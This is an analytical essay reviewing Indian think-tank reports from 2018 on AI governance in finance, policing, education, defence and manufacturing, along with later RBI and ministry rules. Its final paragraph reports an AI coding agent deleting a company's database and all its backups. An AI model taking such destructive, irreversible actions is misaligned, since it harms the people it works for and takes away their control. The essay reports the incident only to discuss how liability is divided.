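Participants at the roundtable said that before working with startups, several established banks made them submit their algorithms for scrutiny and prove that the algorithms did not discriminate. Mohandas writes that the banks wanted to protect both themselves and consumers, while Goudarzi and colleagues mention only protecting the banks. Neither account names a bank or describes a test.

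Reading a credit model's code will rarely reveal bias that comes from its training data. To find it, a bank would have to run the model on many applicants and compare the results for different groups, which it can do only if it knows each applicant's group. A refused applicant would not normally see those results.

Such checks were still far from universal in 2025. Of the 127 institutions that told the Reserve Bank of India they were using or developing AI, 35% tested for bias and fairness, but only during development. 18% kept audit logs and 14% did regular audits. The banks described at the roundtable may have been more careful than most, or their checks may have been less thorough than they sounded.

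Goudarzi and colleagues recommended frequent audits, with the results going instantly to the regulator and the developer. They say that a tool in the payment card industry already worked this way, but they seem to have misread their source, Mohandas, who describes the tool as reporting violations to the card industry's own body. Participants proposed sending audit results to a regulator and a developer for AI.

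They also recommended tiers of transparency based on how critical the system was, how much harm it could do and how sensitive its data was, with different information for different audiences. For the shopkeeper's loan, she might get the main reasons for the refusal, the bank's managers might get error rates for different groups of applicants, and the regulator might get access to the model itself. The draft contains no worked example of this kind, so a company could call almost any level of disclosure a tier.

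The third proposal was for algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm an automated decision system may cause. Goudarzi and colleagues wanted India to develop a framework for the financial sector that would cover bias and unfairness. They did not say who would carry out the assessments or whether anyone outside the company would read them.

### Who pays for a mistake?

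The liability proposals are the most questionable part of the draft. Under what participants called a "remediation model", a developer who noticed a flaw and took steps to fix it would not be liable. A developer who could show due diligence, meaning reasonable precautions during development, would be wholly or partly immune. Participants feared that a simple choice between penalty and acquittal could "kill" AI in India. They had a point, since developers who expect to be punished for every flaw have a reason to hide the ones they find.

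But suppose the shopkeeper's low score came from a programming error, which the developer corrects two months later. By then she has borrowed from a moneylender at a much higher rate. The correction helps later applicants, but she still has to pay the extra interest. Under the remediation model the developer owes her nothing, and the lender may argue that it relied on a careful supplier.

A customer could turn to the Consumer Protection Act of 1986, but she would have to discover the error and then demonstrate the damage. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that liability becomes more complicated when one company provides the service and another built the AI.

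The roundtable also produced tougher ideas. Mohandas records a suggestion of strict liability for more serious offences, which would make a company pay even if it had not been careless. Another was "mystery shopping", where the regulator tests a system anonymously. The draft's recommendations include neither, so they are less strict on developers than the discussion was. The researchers ask regulators to work out who is responsible when AI causes a loss but do not propose an answer.

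Participants thought that if algorithmic bias caused a credit refusal, the bank manager would be responsible to the consumer, although a regulator would probably blame the developer. Vipra warns about such arrangements, using the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are unfairly blamed for automated decisions. A branch manager who only passes on an automated refusal could easily become one.

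It would be better to separate compensation from punishment, as the committee's report to the Reserve Bank of India does. The lender would remain liable for any loss its customers suffer. Supervisors would be lenient about a first failure if the lender had taken precautions such as audits and incident reporting, but not about repeated breaches or gross negligence. Lenders would still have an incentive to admit mistakes, and customers would not have to bear the losses. This may still not help the shopkeeper, because a rejected applicant might not count as a customer and her loss would be hard to measure.

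### Two figures

In their draft, Goudarzi and colleagues cite a fall in HDFC Bank's staff from 90,421 in December 2016 to 84,325 in March 2017, a drop of 6,096, as a sign that automation was already replacing workers. But they give no evidence of what caused the drop. A bank's staff can shrink because it hires fewer people or because more employees leave, and one quarter is a short period. By March 2018, HDFC Bank was back up to about 88,000 employees.

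The draft also puts the 2018 budget for Digital India, the government's digital programme, at Rs. 3,703 crore, or $480 million. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, gave the figure as Rs. 3,073 crore in his budget speech, so the draft swaps two digits. The dollar figure confirms this, since $480 million was about Rs. 3,073 crore at the 2018 rate of about 64 rupees to the dollar, while the draft's figure would imply a rate of 77. The money was for Digital India as a whole, of which AI was only a part.

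### The Reserve Bank's later rules

The 2025 committee made 26 recommendations, several of which address gaps that CIS had identified. It was much more specific than CIS about audits. It recommended that lenders check the training data, the model and its decisions, and bring in independent auditors for complex or high-risk uses, and it classed credit decisions as high-risk. It also recommended that lenders publish information about their use of AI in their annual reports and that customers be able to ask to deal with a human.

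The committee, however, proposed lighter compliance requirements for AI that brings poorer people into the financial system, for example through loans under 100,000 rupees, as long as basic safeguards remained. This could help people like the shopkeeper get a first loan, but it would also mean fewer checks on the models used for people whom a mistake would hurt most.

The overlap does not show that CIS influenced the committee. The committee does not cite CIS or list it among the people and organisations it consulted, and audits and human oversight were common proposals around the world by 2025. Those listed as consulted are mostly banks, technology companies and consultants, and none is a consumer organisation.

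The Reserve Bank has since started to turn such ideas into rules. In a June 2026 draft on model risk, it called for strong human oversight of AI-driven decisions and a way to shut down a harmful model immediately, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In July it proposed that every lender have a board-level committee on data governance, as the news agency ANI reported in *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The July draft also covers data quality and sharing with third parties. It resembles the CIS proposal to regulate data that banks already hold, although even accurate data can record unfair decisions.

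In August the Reserve Bank of India's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers that they, not the algorithm, would be accountable for decisions, according to Raj's *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (2026). TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reports that he also thinks AI could approve borrowers whom humans would have turned down.

On 3 December 2026 the Reserve Bank issued guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, it calls for a framework approved by each institution's board and for independent validation of models from outside suppliers. Some banks had already demanded to see startups' algorithms in 2018, on their own initiative.

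### Who used the finance report

Vipra cites the CIS draft twice, once to support a point about automating back-office work. In the other citation, Vipra calls the draft "Saman et. al.", using Goudarzi's first name, praises its "comprehensive overview" of financial regulation, and repeats its finding that it was unclear how existing rules applied to financial technology companies. Vipra's own proposals differ from those of CIS. Vipra proposes community ownership of data and treats the entry of large technology companies into finance as a threat to competition, whereas CIS had mainly encouraged partnerships.

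The Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law also appears to have used the draft, without credit, in a note by Shetty, Tejnani and Rajput (2021), *Recommendations Report (Limited) on AI and Fintech Governance in India*. The note has a 2020 copyright date, and the society adopted it in January 2021. Its discussion of banking does not name CIS but follows the draft's order and much of its wording, including the odd phrase "off of which actionable insights will be offered". It cites the same two articles on the 2016 withdrawal of banknotes, and it gives the same date as the CIS footnote, 12 April 2018, for a page on the website of DBS, a Singaporean bank.

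The copying also changed the meaning in places. Goudarzi and colleagues wrote that poor networks and a lack of card machines seemed to have dampened the expected exponential growth in digital payments. Shetty and colleagues wrote instead that India had seen exponential growth.

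## Government and manufacturing: early projects and private suppliers

In 2018 Indian officials were talking about AI much more than they were using it. Basu and Hickok looked at the police, education, the armed forces, the courts and general public services, and concluded that in most cases AI was still "on the horizon". They found so little to examine in India that they spent much of their report on the United States, Britain and China. They hoped Indian officials could learn from those countries' mistakes before buying similar systems.

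### What the government was using

Basu and Hickok count 25 government initiatives, 15 users of AI, 20 investors and 21 research, consultancy and industry bodies. They give the number of developers as 38 in one place and 35 in another. The annex has 35 entries, including IBM twice: 11 in law enforcement, 11 in general public services, six in education, five in defence and two in "judicial decision making". The two judicial entries, CaseMine and LegitQuest, help lawyers find related cases. Basu and Hickok found no sign that Indian judges were using AI to make decisions.

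The count of users is more misleading. The annex has 16 entries, and at least seven describe something the organisation had yet to do. The main projects fall into three groups:

| Area | In use | On trial | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Delhi's crime maps; Punjab's face-matching app | Rajasthan's app for identifying suspects and missing people | Crime prediction in every state; a police robot |
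| Education | EkStep's learning platform | None | Dropout prediction in Andhra Pradesh; a course adviser for university students |
| Defence | Daksh, a bomb-disposal robot | Rustom-2 and Lakshya-II drones | Robots that work in teams |
| Public services | Andhra Pradesh's complaints app; sowing advice sent to farmers | Software that assesses the condition of toilets | Crop-price forecasts in Karnataka |

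Several of the systems in use would fail Basu and Hickok's own test for AI. EkStep had reached more than 10,000 government schools in Karnataka, but they write that it "would certainly benefit" from AI, which suggests it used little. Their annex quotes a definition of military robots that excludes machines wholly dependent on an operator, and a soldier steers Daksh by remote control from up to 500 metres away.

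Some of the evidence was also out of date. The defence chapter's description of terrain-mapping tools comes from a military research publication of October 2006. Basu and Hickok also repeat a 2017 forecast that police in five states would have prediction software by March 2018 and police in the rest by the end of the year. They were writing six months after the first deadline but do not say whether any of the five states had met it.

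### Crime maps in Delhi

The Delhi Police's Crime Mapping, Analytics and Predictive System used calls to the police emergency number and satellite images from ISRO. Software grouped incidents that were close together and marked the groups as hot spots on maps, which the police used to decide where to send officers. Joint commissioners sent reports to the police chief every 15 days.

Basu and Hickok also describe a related project for identifying gangs "in real-time" from a dozen crime databases. Their footnote for its name cites a general 2005 computer science paper on combining databases. They write in the main text that the Delhi police had "started using predictive policing methods", but in the annex that the police only aspired to technology-based policing.

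The biggest danger was bad data. Basu and Hickok explain the problem with PredPol, an American system whose supporters point to the crimes that police find in the areas it flags. This is weak evidence that the system works, because police find more crime wherever they send more officers, and the new records can make the same areas look even worse next time. Delhi's maps were probably less exposed to this loop because they used emergency calls from the public, but they would still miss crimes against people who don't call the police.

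National crime statistics have another gap because officials record only the principal offence in each case. If a case involves both rape and murder, they count only the murder. Basu and Hickok mistakenly write that the murder could go uncounted.

If the police stopped and searched a man because he was walking through a hot spot, he could challenge the search in court, but he probably wouldn't know that the officers were there because of a map. Basu and Hickok mention no system for telling him or for handling his complaint. Section 43A would not help him either, because it covered only companies. The report also does not identify the legal basis that *Puttaswamy* required for the maps.

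Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan, who studied how the Delhi Police collected data, wrote in 2020 that the public still knew little about the system's effects. They attributed this to weak accountability and to the broad exceptions for law enforcement in India's right-to-information law.

### Predicting school dropouts

Andhra Pradesh wanted to find children likely to leave school early so that schools could give them individual attention. The state would combine several databases and run them through Microsoft's machine-learning platform. Basu and Hickok describe this as a plan, relying on an article from May 2016.

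By the time the Centre published its case studies, the project had gone further. Microsoft reported that the model used pupils' results, gender and social background, and data on school buildings and teachers. It had identified about 19,500 likely dropouts in the Visakhapatnam district for the 2018–19 school year.

A list of names has an effect only when a teacher or an official acts on it. If the model wrongly leaves a girl off the list, she gets no extra help, and she and her parents have no reason to complain because they don't know the list exists. If it wrongly includes her, she may get useful attention, or her teachers may start to expect less of her. Basu and Hickok warn that software could label students and put them on learning paths that are hard to challenge.

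For opaque education software, the case studies suggest civil claims or right-to-information requests, and they reserve constitutional due process for cases like policing. This understates the girl's legal position. A state government that predicts dropouts is performing a public function, and the case studies argue elsewhere that the full range of fundamental rights then applies. Still, none of these routes is likely to produce a result before she leaves school.

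Basu and Hickok also write that the law had no specific provision for people aged 12 to 18, and that it was unclear whether parents could consent for them. They take the age limits from criminal law on consent to physical harm, which fits school records poorly. The DPDP Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and generally requires a parent's consent.

### Private companies and public duties

According to Basu and Hickok, private companies developed most of the AI that Indian governments were using. For example, the startup Staqu built tools for the police in Punjab and Rajasthan, and Microsoft worked with Andhra Pradesh on schools and citizens' complaints.

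It fits defence much less well. The drones, Daksh and the robot teams came from the government's own Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which is missing from the list of developers. The list does include the Advanced Data Research Institute, a part of the government's space department that was working on crime prediction for the National Crime Records Bureau.

Basu and Hickok also write that much of the funding was private. As evidence, they list investors in startups, such as Reliance, which put $180 million into the education company Embibe. The list shows who financed the suppliers, but not who paid for the public systems. They misprint the government's Digital India budget as Rs. 3,037 crore, a different error from the one in the finance draft, and they cannot say how much of it would go to each sector.

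The role of private companies matters because India's fundamental rights mainly bind the state. Basu and Hickok argue that the government remains responsible whenever it helps to develop or deploy a system, even if a private company wrote the software. They cite *Pradeep Kumar Biswas* (2002), where the Supreme Court asked whether the government controlled a body "financially, functionally or administratively". But the Court was deciding when an organisation counts as part of the state. A police force clearly counts, but a startup that sells it software probably does not.

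A person whom Punjab's app wrongly matches to a criminal record could therefore take the police to court. But the company may be the only one that knows how the app made the match, and it may treat the code as a trade secret. Basu and Hickok illustrate this problem with the case of Eric Loomis, an American who objected when a court used a private company's risk score in sentencing him. He could not examine how the software worked, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed its use in 2016.

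### Would the proposed rules reach the police and the army?

Basu and Hickok wanted the government's contracts with suppliers to be uniform within each sector and to require developers to be transparent and meet constitutional standards. Expert committees would keep checking that developers complied.

Basu and Hickok draw on ALGO-CARE for the content of the rules. British researchers drew up this checklist after studying a police tool for predicting reoffending. It says software must have a lawful purpose and advise officials without replacing their judgment. People must be able to challenge its results, and an outside expert in a court case must be able to investigate how it works. They would also make open-source code the default for government systems.

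The case studies recommend stricter limits on software that predicts human behaviour, could cause serious harm or serves state agents such as the police. A human would always make the final decision in policing and warfare. A system that sends weather advice to farmers could work with much less supervision.

These rules would suit Punjab's face-matching app. A contract with Staqu could require the company to disclose the software's error rates and let a defendant's expert test it. The police could also forbid officers from treating a match as proof, although officers in a hurry might still do so.

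Contract rules are harder to apply to Delhi's crime maps, because the police developed them with ISRO, and without a private supplier there is no supplier's contract to put the rules in. The same is true of weapons that DRDO designs itself. The constitution still applies to these bodies, and Basu and Hickok propose that departments assess their own systems with outside review. But the contract rules, the most concrete part of the proposal, would not cover these systems.

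Security agencies also buy from private companies. Innefu Labs was working with the Border Security Force and the Central Reserve Police Force to forecast protests from social media posts. A contract could impose duties on Innefu, but both forces are exempt from most of the right-to-information law, as is DRDO. A protester would struggle to find out that a forecast existed, let alone challenge it. Basu and Hickok do not discuss this exemption. They suggest a permanent committee to review government AI but leave open what powers it would have and how much it would publish, so it is unclear whether it could inspect a secret system.

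The case studies also cite a proposal for courts to give a public body the benefit of the doubt while a system is new, then hold another hearing once they have evidence of its effects. This would let useful experiments go ahead, but anyone the system harmed in the meantime would have to wait for the second hearing.

In the report, Basu and Hickok argue that commanders must use their judgment up to the last moment before an attack, and that using a fully autonomous weapon could violate this duty. Yet they advise India, which was chairing United Nations talks on such weapons, to stay neutral between the countries that wanted a ban and those that opposed one. Neutrality may have helped India as chair, but it is an odd recommendation given their argument that the weapons may be unlawful.

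### NITI Aayog's strategy and the later guidelines

NITI Aayog published its national AI strategy as a discussion paper in June 2018. It chose healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the areas where AI could do most for social welfare. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, CIS's response by Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, welcomed the strategy but objected to the omission of defence, manufacturing and services.

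Abraham and colleagues' most serious criticism concerned surveillance. NITI Aayog had suggested that smart cities monitor people's movements and social media activity to keep the public safe. The researchers thought this conflicted with constitutional due process and with the principle that the police need reasonable grounds for suspicion. They also disliked the description of India as an "ideal test-bed" for AI when it had no comprehensive privacy law.

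They wanted the public to be able to audit AI that the government uses, especially where it affects fundamental rights. Machines that can physically hurt people would need a kill switch, and a human would have to be involved wherever safety or rights were at significant risk. These demands are firmer than most of the recommendations Basu and Hickok published later that year.

For private systems, Abraham and colleagues say that Indian law already allows reverse engineering, and they cite "Section 107 of the Indian Copyrights Act". The Act has only 79 sections. Section 107 is the fair-use provision in American copyright law, and India's exceptions for studying software are in Section 52. Indian law does allow some reverse engineering, but this would not give anyone access to the data used to train a model.

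CIS continued to make the constitutional argument. When NITI Aayog released a working document on responsible AI in July 2020, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon praised it in *Comments on the Working Document* for accepting that responsible AI must fulfil constitutional responsibilities. Basu and Hickok had made a similar argument in 2018, though NITI Aayog may not have got the idea from them.

The AI governance guidelines that the electronics ministry published in November 2025 are lighter than CIS had wanted. They set out seven principles, including fairness and accountability, and advise against a separate AI law for now. They rely largely on existing laws and voluntary industry measures, and recommend a governance group, an expert committee and a national database of AI incidents. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Indian law still deals with AI mainly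 by extending established legal principles.

Basu and Hickok also wanted to build on existing law, but they would have given suppliers contractual duties that the government could enforce. A company's voluntary promise does very little for someone the police have wrongly identified. The incident database could help that person more if the police reported their mistakes, because it might show that the same software had failed elsewhere.

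### Manufacturing and services

CIS published both a report on its January 2018 manufacturing roundtable and a full study of the sector. The study, *AI and the Manufacturing and Services Industry in India*, by Jujjavarapu, Hickok and Sinha, appeared between March and September 2018. Its latest web references date from March, and Basu and Hickok cited it in September.

Jujjavarapu and colleagues studied electronics, heavy electrical equipment, cars, agriculture (which they counted as manufacturing) and IT services. They chose industries where companies were already using AI or seemed likely to, and left out textiles because they had learned that the industry was not using AI. Their sample therefore leans towards adopters, but they still found that adoption was not widespread, though it was furthest along in IT services.

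Basu and Hickok accepted a product as AI if its maker called it that or if it seemed to do "brain related" work. They took this idea, and their distinction between brain and muscles, from the roundtable. The study misquotes a forecast by the consultancy Accenture, giving the amount AI could add to India's economy by 2035 as $975 billion instead of $957 billion.

The roundtable covered uses, jobs and safety, though few of its examples came from factories. The Centre for Internet and Society mentions Wipro's Holmes and TCS's Ignio, which automated software maintenance, and TartanSense, which used drone images to help farmers manage crops. Participants thought AI could also make Indian mines safer by sending machines into places too dangerous for people, as other countries were already doing.

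Participants were optimistic about jobs and thought the panic over mass unemployment might be exaggerated. They compared AI to the mobile phone, which they said had made workers more efficient without taking their jobs, and pointed to the new work Uber and Ola had created for drivers. But the event report contains no employment figures, and its list of those present includes no unions, who might have asked whether driving for Ola pays as well as the factory job it replaces.

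Some participants must have been less relaxed, because the group also discussed a "robot tax" on companies that replace people with machines. Participants agreed that workers would need retraining and suggested teaching AI in engineering colleges, which would help future graduates more than current assembly-line workers. Jujjavarapu and colleagues begin their study more gloomily, with reports of stagnant job growth and even job losses.

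Participants at the meeting barely discussed workers' data. The closest example was an American court case about a Houston school district that used an algorithm to decide on teachers' employment and promotion, without letting anyone see how it evaluated them. Otherwise, participants mostly discussed how startups could get the data that large companies were hoarding.

Factory workers now have more direct reasons to worry about this. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* describes how a startup called Egolab asked Indian manufacturers for footage of people assembling and machining products, to use as AI data. In return, it offered the factories free "efficiency reports" showing how workers spent their time, whether they were idle and even whether they gathered for a few seconds.

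On safety, participants discussed kill switches for machines that work alongside people, and whether developers could build moral standards into AI. The kill switch is the more practical idea, because a robot arm that is about to hit someone needs to stop, which requires no understanding of ethics.

The group wanted India to deal with product liability, consumer protection and data protection separately instead of writing a single AI policy. It did not work out who should pay if a machine made by one company, running software from another, injures a worker employed by a third. How to divide liability among the companies behind an AI system is still an open question in a recent paper described by ThePrint. One of the paper's examples, reported in April 2026, is an AI coding agent that deleted the database of a software company called PocketOS and all the backups in nine seconds. The example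 is relevant to the roundtable's hope that AI would clear the backlog of software maintenance.
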